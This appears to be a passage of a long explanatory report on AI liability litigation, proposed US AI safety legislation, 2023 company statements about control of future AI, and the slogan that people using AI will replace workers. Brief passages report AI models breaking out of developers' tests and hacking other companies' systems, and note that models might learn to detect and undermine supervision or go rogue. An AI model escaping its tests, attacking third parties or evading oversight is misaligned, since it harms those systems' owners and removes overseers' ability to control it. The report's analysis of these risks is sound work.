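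That line would have been hard to apply at trial, because if a chatbot keeps a distressed teenager talking, its design causes harm through its words. But Garcia's case never went to trial. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle it and several others, without admitting liability in their court filings, Fortune (2026) reported. The court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

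Conway's order remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts may follow or ignore. In February, the lawyer Clay Calvert wrote in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) that the settlements left the main questions about chatbots unresolved, and he predicted lengthy litigation.

### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI faces similar claims in California. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, claim that the product had a defective design and inadequate warnings, and that OpenAI was negligent. They are also suing Altman personally.

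OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but saying that a full reading of the chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. It also blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to the filing, quoted in LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen's death*. The terms OpenAI relied on forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its safeguards or use it for self-harm, according to Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*.

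The misuse defence is a legal version of Altman's "tool users do as well", and his testimony may be an obstacle to it. When Ossoff asked in 2023 how OpenAI thought about children, Altman said that users had to be 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission. "But we understand that people get around those safeguards all the time," he added, and so OpenAI tried to design a safe product. Earlier in the hearing he had named content that encourages self-harm among the things GPT-4 refused to produce, and Marcus had told the senators that another chatbot seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide. After that hearing, it would be hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a teenager talking to a chatbot about suicide.

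OpenAI's separate argument about causation may be stronger. Even if the product was defective, the Raines must show that the defect contributed to their son's death, and a jury could decide that his earlier suicidal thoughts and the repeated advice to seek help weigh against that.

According to Lawler, OpenAI also argued that Section 230 bars the lawsuit. This is hard to reconcile with what Altman told Graham. The argument may not reflect what Altman believes, since lawyers usually raise every defence they can at the start of a case, partly because a court may not let them add one later. But the senators had asked what protection the company would claim, and it claimed Section 230 when a family sued.

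The Raine case appears not to have reached a verdict by December 2026, and OpenAI faces other lawsuits. In April a federal judge allowed a case to proceed over a man who killed his mother and then himself, in which ChatGPT allegedly played a part (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The misuse defence is weaker against a claim on the mother's behalf, since she was not the one talking to ChatGPT. On 14 October eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI using the same lawyers (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

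### The SAFE AI Act draft

Blaming the user makes sense only if a user did something wrong. In some recent incidents, AI models broke out of their developers' own tests and hacked into other companies' systems. No customer was involved, so nobody had misused a product. The hacked companies would also have trouble with ordinary product liability, which mainly covers injury and property damage, because they may have lost only money and data. They could sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the developer had been careless.

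Representative Sara Jacobs mentioned such incidents on 19 November 2026, when she and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) described safety requirements for the most advanced models, outside checks on developers' work, civil penalties, and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

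The sponsors released a discussion draft within about two weeks. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A third party is anyone other than the developer and its customer, such as a company whose systems the model attacked.

This would take the law some way from Graham's ladder, which can fail but doesn't take actions. If developers were liable however careful they had been, the closest precedent would be the old common-law rule for people who keep wild animals. A tiger's owner has to pay for the harm it does even if the cage was well built, because the owner chose to keep a dangerous animal that nobody can fully control. Calling a model a tool would not help its developer much in court under such a law.

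The SAFE AI Act was still a draft in early December 2026, and Beyer had said the sponsors were seeking comments on the text. Other members of Congress were also working on liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

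The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws, as IBM had asked in 2023. The SAFE AI Act and two other major bills on advanced AI would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, considered this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. All three bills would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate the models themselves. Montgomery had told Graham the country didn't need that kind of agency.

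## What the same companies said about more powerful AI

In the same months of 2023, Altman and senior people at Microsoft, Google and Anthropic called chatbots tools and also warned that later AI systems might kill everyone.

### "Lights out"

On 12 January, two months before he told ABC News that GPT-4 was very much in human control, Altman took a question at an investors' event in San Francisco about his best and worst cases for AI. He said that in the best case, AI might help people learn more in one year than humanity had learned in 70,000. The worst case, which *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023) also reported, was "lights out for all of us".

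*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records a fuller answer. Altman's main short-term worry was "accidental misuse" by someone who got hold of a very powerful system. He did not expect an AI to wake up and decide to be evil, and he thought people who imagined this revealed a lot about themselves. But when another questioner asked about self-driving cars, he treated artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a separate problem. He said that engineers had decades of practice at making new machines safe, and that much of it would carry over to cars. AGI needed new standards because the stakes were so high and irreversible mistakes were so easy to imagine.

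Altman also said that making AI more capable and making it safer were "almost the same thing", since progress on each had helped the other. One reader of the transcript objected that what matters is how safe a system is by the time it can do something dangerous. The reader argued that weak systems were never going to kill anyone, so reaching strong ones sooner does not make AI safer.

### Plans for AGI and superintelligence

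Six weeks later, on 24 February, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company wrote that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, and that it would be delighted if they were right, but that it would "operate as if these risks are existential". It planned to release gradually stronger systems so that people could adapt while the stakes were low. If the harms of releasing them came to outweigh the benefits, it would change its plans significantly. It did not explain how anyone would know when that had happened.

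The blogger Scott Alexander criticized this in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, where he imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. He liked OpenAI's post, but complained, in a passage that RealClearBooks (2023) also carried, that the company would go on behaving normally until "some indefinite point". The comparison is a little harsh, since oil was already warming the planet and hardly anyone thought ChatGPT could cause an extinction. But Alexander was right that it is hard to hold a company to a promise to be careful later if the company doesn't say when.

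On 22 May, six days after his Senate appearance, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by joining a project run by governments or by agreeing to limit how much AI could improve each year. They also wanted an international authority, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, that could audit the most advanced projects and restrict the use of their systems. They wrote that how to make a superintelligence safe was "an open research question".

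They also explained why OpenAI was building something it considered so dangerous. They expected it to make the world much better, and they thought stopping its development would take something like global surveillance, which still might not work.

### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind.

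Kevin Scott of Microsoft also signed, as did James Manyika of Google, who had said of Bard in April that "there's nobody there". Manyika's two positions are compatible, since a machine can be dangerous without being conscious, just as a virus can.

The sentence is so short that people could sign it for different reasons. One signatory might have feared that terrorists would use AI to design a plague, and another that an AI would escape its makers and act against them. In the first case the AI is still a tool. The sentence also doesn't specify which systems the signatories had in mind; the phrase "future AI systems" appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* but not in the text they signed.

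### The Superalignment team

OpenAI was much more specific about control on 5 July, when it announced a new research team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It admitted that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI", or for preventing one from "going rogue". OpenAI wrote that such a system seemed far off but could arrive before the end of the decade.

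It explained why the method that had worked for ChatGPT would fail. In fine-tuning, people rate a model's replies, and the company adjusts the model towards the replies they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good reply from a bad one. If a model much cleverer than its raters writes a million lines of code that they can't follow, they can rate only how good the code looks, so the model learns to write code that looks good.

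OpenAI's answer was to build an AI system about as able as a human researcher and have it do most of the work of aligning stronger ones. Getting there would take several steps:

1. **Training.** People would use AI systems to help them judge the output of other AI systems. Researchers would also study how a model that has learned from tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't.
2. **Checking.** Automated searches would look for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
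3. **Testing the checks.** Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods caught them.

The difficulty is that people have to be able to trust the first automated researcher before they rely on its work. The third step addresses this, but a model that someone deliberately made bad may be easier to catch than one that went wrong unexpectedly. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that models might learn to detect supervision and undermine it.

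Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, described a more modest goal in an interview after the announcement. He said he had no idea how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and doubted that anyone did. But people only had to work out how to align the next generation of models, he said, which was a much easier problem. This makes the plan more plausible, but it also makes its success depend on each generation being only a little stronger than the last.

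The company gave itself four years, until July 2027, and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

### Amodei's testimony

On 25 July Amodei appeared before the subcommittee that had questioned Altman in May. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he divided the risks of AI by when he expected them. He said that bias, false statements and breaches of privacy were already present. Within two or three years, AI might help people cause large-scale destruction, especially with biological weapons. Later still, AI itself might become hard to control.

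He based the middle forecast partly on six months of work with biosecurity experts, which examined the steps in making a biological weapon that require knowledge a person can't find on Google or in a textbook. The models of 2023 could help with some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from there, using three trends that he said multiply together. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, the chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. On those figures, the effective computing power used to train a model would grow roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 400 times in two years. The calculation doesn't show how much more a model could do as a result.

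Amodei was clearer than Altman about why control might become harder. He wrote that at present "most AI systems are passive and merely converse with users". As they gained autonomy and the ability to act on the world directly, they might become harder to control and, in the most extreme case, threaten humanity as a whole. Like Altman, he thought the systems of 2023 were manageable because they were passive, but he added, as Altman did not in his ABC interview, that he expected this passivity to end.

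Richard Blumenthal asked Amodei about Auto-GPT, the program that had a chatbot pursue a goal by itself. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, Amodei said that such programs repurposed systems that nobody had designed as agents. He said they were not very effective yet and he saw little danger in them for now, but they might be "a taste of the future". He said that where AI was heading was "quite concerning to me". He expected truly autonomous models to arrive later than the biological risks, though perhaps not much later.

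He also warned about the present, writing that strict safety tests might slow AI development substantially, given "the current difficulty of controlling AI systems even where safety is prioritized". He told the senators that it was hard to find all the bad things a model might do without first releasing it widely. In March, Anthropic had advertised Claude as having "a high degree of reliability and predictability". A product can be reliable in ordinary use and still surprise its makers, so both statements may be fair, but a customer who had read only the advertisement would have had no reason to expect such surprises.

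### LeCun's alternative

Meta's executives did not sign the extinction statement, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, thought the fear behind it was mistaken. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both signed. He argued that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate. In his view, humans have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and a machine would have it only if someone built it in.

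He also set out a design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and later called it objective-driven AI. A chatbot produces one word after another and contains no goal that an engineer could read or change. LeCun's system would have three main parts: a "world model" that predicts the outcome of a given action, a set of objectives that scores each predicted outcome, and a planner that searches for the actions with the best score. People would write some of the objectives as guardrails, which the system couldn't alter by learning.

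Suppose someone asks a household robot built this way to bring a pan of soup to the table. The quickest route takes ten seconds but passes the hot pan over a child's head. Another goes around the child and takes fifteen seconds. The world model predicts what would happen on each route, a guardrail rules out the first, and the robot takes the second. The robot doesn't need to be kind or care about the child, because however clever it becomes, it can only carry out plans that satisfy the guardrails.

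The main objection is that people are bad at writing down what they want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this general point to the senators at the July hearing, though he was not answering LeCun. He called it the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. His example was social media companies, which trained their algorithms to maximise clicks. The algorithms learned to do this by manipulating users and polarising societies.

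A guardrail against burning people does not stop the robot from blocking a fire exit. The robot's makers can add a rule about exits, and then more rules, but a more capable planner considers more plans, including ones they never thought to forbid. Each guardrail also relies on the system recognising harm in the outcomes it predicts, and Gary Marcus had told the same subcommittee in May that nobody knew how to build a system that fully understands harm.

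LeCun expected engineers to improve the guardrails gradually, as they had made jet engines safe over decades of use. That is a good answer as long as the mistakes are small enough to learn from. Bengio raised a different problem, telling The New Yorker Radio Hour that even if scientists worked out how to build safe AI, somebody elsewhere with enough computing power could choose to build unsafe AI.

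One advantage of LeCun's design over chatbots is that people would write its objectives. Russell told the senators that with language models "we don't even know what their objectives are". But LeCun was proposing to replace the technology behind GPT-4, which he considered a dead end on the way to human-level AI. His optimism about control therefore offers little support to companies that hoped to reach superintelligence by improving the models they had.

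### Whether the warnings contradict the assurances

The best defence of the companies is that "tool" described GPT-4 and the warnings were about later systems. OpenAI made this distinction in May, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the risks of existing systems seemed "commensurate with other Internet technologies", and that they did not want to burden such systems with the licences and audits they were proposing for superintelligence. Amodei gave a reason for it: existing systems mostly just talk. Even Bengio agreed about current systems. When David Remnick told him Altman had said that an AI was very unlikely to break free of human control, Bengio asked whether Altman meant current systems or future ones. Remnick said current ones, and Bengio agreed with Altman but said there was "a real risk" in the future.

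Some of the warnings, such as Altman's about accidental misuse and Amodei's about biological weapons, were consistent with calling AI a tool because they concerned how people might use it. If a terrorist used a language model to make a plague, the model would be doing what its user wanted.

So Altman's statements to ABC and the Senate don't contradict the warnings. But that defence doesn't work for what he told Remnick in an interview that The New Yorker released on 5 June, six days after the extinction statement. He said he didn't believe OpenAI was on a path to build a creature, which was a claim about the future.

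If Altman meant a conscious creature, there is still no conflict. If he meant something that acts on its own initiative, the forecast is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement a month later that it had no way to prevent a superintelligence from going rogue, since a rogue AI would be acting on its own initiative. Altman could reply that he expected his researchers to find a way in time. But then his forecast depended on their success, which OpenAI had described in February as "far from guaranteed", and listeners had no way of knowing about this condition.

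OpenAI never specified where the line between the two kinds of system lay. The May post refers to "a significant capability threshold" without defining it. OpenAI did not expect a sharp change. It had written in February that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", and Altman had told his audience in January that the transition would be much blurrier than people thought. If every model is only slightly more capable and independent than the last, a company can justify calling each one a tool about as well as it could the one before, and never reach a model at which it has to stop.

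Altman told the public that GPT-4 posed no threat to human control but that a later system might, and he didn't say what signs to look for. Amodei came closest to giving them. He named autonomy and the ability to act directly on the world, and he wanted regulators to test whether a system could escape control. OpenAI's products had begun to show the signs he named by January 2025, when the company released an agent that could place orders on the web. Nobody in 2023 could have measured the risk precisely, and Amodei admitted that the science of testing was in its infancy, but the companies could still have described what to watch for.

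### What became of the team

The Superalignment team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its work to other research groups, as Quartz reported. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). Four days after that article, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it had promised. At least eight more researchers had left by late August, including John Schulman, one of the company's founders, according to Fortune (2024).

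OpenAI's most concrete response to its own warning, which had named leaders, a budget and a deadline, was gone before a quarter of the time to that deadline had passed. This does not prove that OpenAI stopped working on the problem.

By late 2026 developers were using the vocabulary of 2023 more loosely. In 2023 OpenAI had reserved "superintelligence" for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". In October 2026 Satya Nadella of Microsoft put "the Super Intelligence Era" in the title of a post about models that companies already use. He seems to have meant advanced AI in general, so the title is weak evidence that anyone has built what OpenAI described. A November 2026 report by the evaluation group METR is more informative. It found rapid growth in the abilities that models need for AI research, which OpenAI had hoped to hand to an automated researcher. OpenAI forecast that superintelligence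 could arrive this decade, which has about three years left.

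## "AI won't replace you, a person using AI will"

Most workers in 2023 worried less about superintelligence than about their jobs, and the answer they heard most often was "AI won't replace you, a person using AI will." An economist, a chip company's chief executive and a Harvard professor all gave versions of this slogan within about three months. Like Altman's "a tool, not a creature", it treats AI as something people use, but it is also a warning that workers could lose their jobs to people who use it. The slogan is much older than ChatGPT and seems to have started with language teachers.

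### Teachers, then radiologists

People usually credit the version about teachers to Ray Clifford of the Defense Language Institute, the American military's language school in Monterey, California. *Introduction* (2016), the opening chapter of a handbook on language learning and technology, quotes him as saying that computers will not replace teachers, but that "teachers who use computers will replace teachers who don't". It takes the quotation from a 2008 publication by Healey and colleagues and gives no date or occasion for the remark.

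The line is usually dated to the 1980s, which is plausible. In 1987 Clifford gave the opening speech at a Monterey conference on teaching languages by computer, and a journal published it as *The Status of Computer-Assisted Language Instruction* (1987). But this doesn't prove that he used the line in the speech.

The wording changed as people repeated it. *Never Send a Teacher to do a Machine's Job* (2015), a post from the language software company Transparent Language, attributed to Clifford the prediction that teachers who use technology "well" would replace those who do not. The added "well" means that merely using technology would not protect a teacher from being replaced. A World Bank blog post made the same prediction about teachers without crediting anyone, and added that technology would replace some of the things they do.

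Radiologists took up the line after Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace them. In 2016 he compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on breast radiology, recalls him saying that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave the reply that spread: "AI won't replace radiologists, but radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't." According to the *Summary of the proceedings of the International Forum 2021*, a speaker for the Chinese Society of Radiology quoted it there and said that it was becoming reality in China.

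In the interview study *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system*, a consultant radiologist repeated the slogan almost word for word without crediting anyone. Another radiologist in the study remembered getting different advice about five years earlier, when a senior colleague told them to train in interventional radiology, which involves carrying out procedures on patients, because AI couldn't take over practical skills.

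### Geneva, Taipei and Harvard

The economist Richard Baldwin applied the line to everybody in May 2023, at the World Economic Forum's Growth Summit in Geneva. AI came up repeatedly at the summit, according to Whiting's *Growth Summit 2023* (2023). "AI won't take your job," Baldwin said, "it's somebody using AI that will take your job." The Star's *How to work with AI* (2023) said he was right, "at least for the time being".

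A year later, Baldwin told a reporter that he wasn't sure he had coined the phrase (Business Insider's *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024)). He also compared AI to a lawn mower or a power drill, which makes a job easier without replacing the person who does it. The lawn mower example also shows how a tool can reduce the number of jobs, which he may not have intended. A mower needs a gardener, but an estate that buys one needs fewer gardeners than it did when they used scythes.

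Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, gave his version at the end of May to graduates of National Taiwan University in Taipei. Some people worried that AI might take their jobs, he said, but "someone who is an expert with AI will". According to the headline of Shin (2023), *Nvidia’s CEO just gave a graduation speech about the future of work*, he said that AI wouldn't steal jobs. But the transcript in DIGITIMES shows that, moments before the line about AI experts, Huang had told the graduates that automated tasks would make some jobs obsolete.

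In August, Harvard Business Review put the slogan in the headline of an interview with Karim Lakhani, a professor at Harvard Business School. Lakhani was talking mainly about companies, and a summary by the law firm Foley begins with his view that most of them have no choice but to adopt AI. He called the change inevitable, but saw good news for those who were behind, because the cost of catching up "keeps getting lower and lower" (ArnoldIT's *A New Fear* (2023)).

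Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and now runs an AI teaching company and an investment fund, repeated the slogan in Bangkok in July 2024. According to Slashdot's *AI Won't Replace Human Workers* (2024), he said that "maybe" people who use AI would replace people who don't. By the Davos meeting in January 2026 he had apparently dropped the "maybe", based on a quotation in a newsletter from the consultancy Global Advisors.

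| Speaker | When | Who takes the job | Did the speaker run an AI business? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Clifford | Probably the 1980s | Teachers who use computers | No, he worked at a language school |
| Curtis Langlotz | By 2021 | Radiologists who use AI | No, he was a radiologist at Stanford |
| Richard Baldwin | May 2023 | "Somebody using AI" | No, he is an economist |
| Jensen Huang | May 2023, and often since | "An expert with AI" | Yes, Nvidia makes AI chips |
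| Karim Lakhani | August 2023 | "Humans with AI" | No, he is a professor |
| Andrew Ng | July 2024 | "Maybe" people who use AI | Yes, in teaching and investment |

The slogan therefore didn't start as an AI company's advertisement, although it later proved useful for selling AI.

### Did Altman say it?

Many websites credit the slogan to Sam Altman. In March 2026 a Forbes column, reposted as *Twelve Quotes About AI*, listed it first and attributed it to him without giving a source. The column's author said he had "scoured the internet" for the quotations.

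The quotation attributed to Sam Altman appears to have no primary source. *No Evidence Confirms Sam Altman's AI Quote on Human Replacement* (Solomon M., 2026) found nothing in Altman's own channels or OpenAI's. On the same day, the same minor cryptocurrency news site published *Sam Altman Discusses AI's Impact on Employment* (Solomon M., 2026), which stated that Altman had "recently noted" exactly those words. The second article also acknowledged that nobody had confirmed the quotation, which was circulating through an account on X called Coinvo.

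In 2023 Altman gave people reason to believe the slogan, but he was often blunter than it about job losses. In June he told an audience in India that AI systems were "not very good at all at doing whole jobs" (Mollman, 2023). He had made the same point to the Senate in May, with the phrase "tasks, not jobs". That year he also told The Atlantic that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop", and complained that many people working on AI pretended it would only ever be a supplement.

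### Three claims in one sentence

The slogan combines two claims and strongly hints at a third:

1. AI will not do whole jobs on its own.
2. People who use AI will outcompete people who don't.
3. If you learn to use AI, you will keep your job.

The claim that AI won't do whole jobs is hard to disprove, because "a person using AI" could be almost anybody. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. One could say that people using AI, Klarna's managers, had replaced the work of those agents. Altman has described entrepreneurs in India trying to build "zero person" startups that rely on prompts for software, legal work and customer support (Fortune (2026)). Even such a company has a founder who types the prompts. Altman's argument that GPT-4 "waits for someone to give it an input" has the same loophole. The slogan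 is informative to workers only if the person using AI is a rival who does the same kind of work.

The advice to learn AI assumes that there is a skill to learn and that not everyone will learn it. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) divides tools into those that work with an expert and those that replace the expertise, such as the automatic gearbox. Drivers once had to learn to use a clutch, and most new drivers never will. Nobody loses a driving job to someone better at using an automatic gearbox, because using one takes almost no skill. If AI becomes easier to use every year, as Lakhani said catching up does, workers who learn it early may not keep their head start.

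### Ten workers and a hundred cases

Even if every worker learns AI and uses it well, some may lose their jobs. Suppose a firm appeals against parking fines for drivers. It receives 100 cases a day, and each of its ten workers handles ten. The firm then buys an AI tool that drafts the letters and raises each user's output by 25%, to 12.5 cases a day.

If four workers learn the tool, they handle 50 cases. Five of the other six can handle the remaining 50, so the firm no longer needs one of the workers who hasn't learned it. If eight learn it, they handle all 100 cases and the other two have nothing to do. Up to this point the slogan is accurate, because the only workers the firm can do without are those who haven't learned the tool.

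If all ten workers learn to use AI, they can handle 125 cases, but only 100 arrive, so eight workers are enough. The other two lose their jobs even though they use AI every day and are as good at it as anyone else in the office.

Each worker was still right to learn the tool. If the other nine have learned it, a worker who refuses will almost certainly be one of the two who lose their jobs, while a worker who learns it has a one in five chance of being let go if the manager chooses at random. But the advice can't save all ten jobs, because learning the tool affects who stays without bringing in more cases. The workers can't save their jobs by agreeing not to use it either, because a rival firm might adopt it, cut its price and take their customers. This is closer to what Lakhani was telling companies.

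The number of jobs depends on demand:

| Cases a day | Workers needed if everyone uses the tool |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8 |
| 110 | 9 (8.8, rounded up) |
| 125 | 10 |
| 150 | 12 |

Demand may well rise, since the tool cuts the labour needed for each case by a fifth. If labour is the firm's only cost and it lowers its price to match, drivers can buy 125 appeals for what 100 used to cost. All ten workers keep their jobs if drivers still spend the same total on appeals, and the firm can hire if they spend more. But if drivers already appeal against every fine worth contesting, demand won't rise and two workers will lose their jobs.

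Demand for radiology has so far risen. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which modelled radiologists' work task by task, predicted that growth in the number of scans would probably offset the time AI saves. It predicted that the need for radiologists would keep growing over the next five years, but more slowly, and that job losses were unlikely. In farming, demand did not rise enough to protect jobs, because people eat only so much. A reader of the Slashdot article about Ng pointed out that tractors replaced only the farmers who didn't use them, and that most farmers lost their jobs as a result.

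Ng argued that if AI automates 20 to 30% of a job, "the job is going to be there". But a tool that takes over 20% of everyone's work raises output by 25%, as in the parking firm. If it takes over 30%, there is only enough work for seven of every ten workers unless demand grows.

Saved time doesn't always lead to job cuts, though. Cappelli (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction*, gives the example of school principals who spend 20% of their time on reports. A school that saves this time still needs a principal, who spends it on other work. The parking firm's arithmetic applies best where many people do the same work from a shared pile, as in call centres and claims offices.

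Huang himself gave the missing condition when he told CNN that gains in productivity would turn into lost jobs "if the world runs out of ideas" (3DTested's *Jensen Huang adds voice to those warning of AI-induced job losses*). He thinks it won't, and had said in 2023 that "humans have a lot of ideas" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI will create a world*). That may be right for the world as a whole, but a single office can still run out of work, such as parking fines to process.

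Romero (2024), in *AI Won't Take Your Job, a Person Using AI Will*, argued more optimistically that the person who replaces you will be you, once you start using AI. He argued that nearly everyone will end up using it, so a random AI user is unlikely to take your job. However, two people at the parking firm had to leave even though everyone there ended up using AI.

### IBM's unfilled jobs

In the same week as Baldwin's remark, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or suspend hiring for back-office roles that AI could do, such as some in human resources. This could shrink its workforce without dismissals. About 26,000 IBM employees worked in roles that didn't involve customers, and Krishna said he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30% of them over five years. That comes to 7,800 jobs, which Fortune (2023) and others reported as a hiring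 freeze.

Spread evenly over five years, 7,800 jobs is 1,560 a year, or 6% of the 26,000. Many large employers lose at least that share of their staff to resignations and retirements every year, so IBM could have reached the total just by leaving vacancies open.

The slogan doesn't cover jobs that a company never advertises. A graduate who might have applied for one hasn't lost it to a person using AI, unless an IBM executive counts as that person, and learning to write better prompts wouldn't have brought the vacancy back. Two weeks later, IBM's Christina Montgomery told senators that AI was "just a tool". IBM's plan is consistent with that, because an employer can use a tool to avoid hiring.

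IBM did go on to automate work in human resources, but its executives gave different accounts of how much. Business Insider reported in 2024, citing the company's marketing chief, that the department had shrunk from 800 people to 60. In 2025 Krishna told The Wall Street Journal that AI had done the work of a couple of hundred people there, and that IBM's total employment had risen because it had hired more programmers and salespeople. If so, demand for other workers kept up the total number of jobs, but it would not necessarily have helped people in human resources, who may not have been able to program or sell.

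### Do people who use AI do better?

The best early evidence that workers with AI outperform those without it came from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support agents at a software company that was introducing an AI assistant to suggest replies during customer chats. The company gave it to agents at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled agents barely improved.

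The study supports the claim that people who use AI outperform people who don't, at least in routine work where the AI has many good examples to learn from. It is now mainly of historical interest because the assistant was older and weaker than ChatGPT. It measured output per agent, so it can't show how many agents a company will want to employ once it adopts AI.

How the 14% was distributed fits the slogan less well. The assistant helped beginners catch up with experts, while experienced agents who adopted it gained little and lost some of their advantage from years of practice. Workers who hear the slogan probably expect learning AI to set them apart, but here using it narrowed the gap between workers.

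People who use AI can also do worse, as some of the Boston consultants did with GPT-4. The lawyer Peter LoDuca got into trouble in 2023 after his firm filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Newer models make such mistakes less often, but Clifford's "well" or Huang's "expert" is still a sensible addition to the slogan.

Employers may reward people for using AI whether or not they produce more. A survey by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, found that 60% of executives were considering cutting employees who refuse to adopt AI, according to Angelo (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won’t lose your job to AI*. Workers who used AI were three times as likely to have had a promotion and a pay rise in the past year. Ambitious people may be more likely both to try new tools and to win promotion, so the survey doesn't show that AI caused the promotions.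 But if your manager plans to dismiss people who don't use AI, the slogan is correct where you work, for reasons that have little to do with productivity. (In the same survey, 29% of workers said they were sabotaging their company's AI strategy.)

### Young workers

If learning to use AI protected people from being replaced, young workers should have done well. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, called the idea of replacing junior staff with AI the dumbest thing he had ever heard, partly because they were probably a company's cheapest employees and "the most leaned into your AI tools" (Willison (2025)).

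Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen first reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. They used records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers, to compare age groups in occupations where AI could do much or little of the work. They also controlled for changes at each employer, so that company-wide job cuts would not distort the result. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work, and did not show up in the same way where people used it to assist their work.

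In August 2026 the same researchers found, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, that employment in this group was 19% below that of its peers. As the title indicates, they did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

These figures cast doubt on the promise that learning AI will keep you employed, but they can't disprove it. The researchers classified people by occupation, not by whether they personally used AI, so the young people who kept their jobs may have been the skilled users. The figures also don't prove that AI caused the gap, because other changes since 2022, such as higher interest rates, may have hurt some occupations more than others.

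*Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This looks like IBM's plan on a national scale, with employers keeping their staff and hiring fewer newcomers. One would also expect this pattern if employers were merely nervous about AI and waiting to see what it could do.

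*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people had fallen in Canada too, but it had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something besides AI is probably responsible for part of the fall. This is a good reason to be careful about the French and American results.

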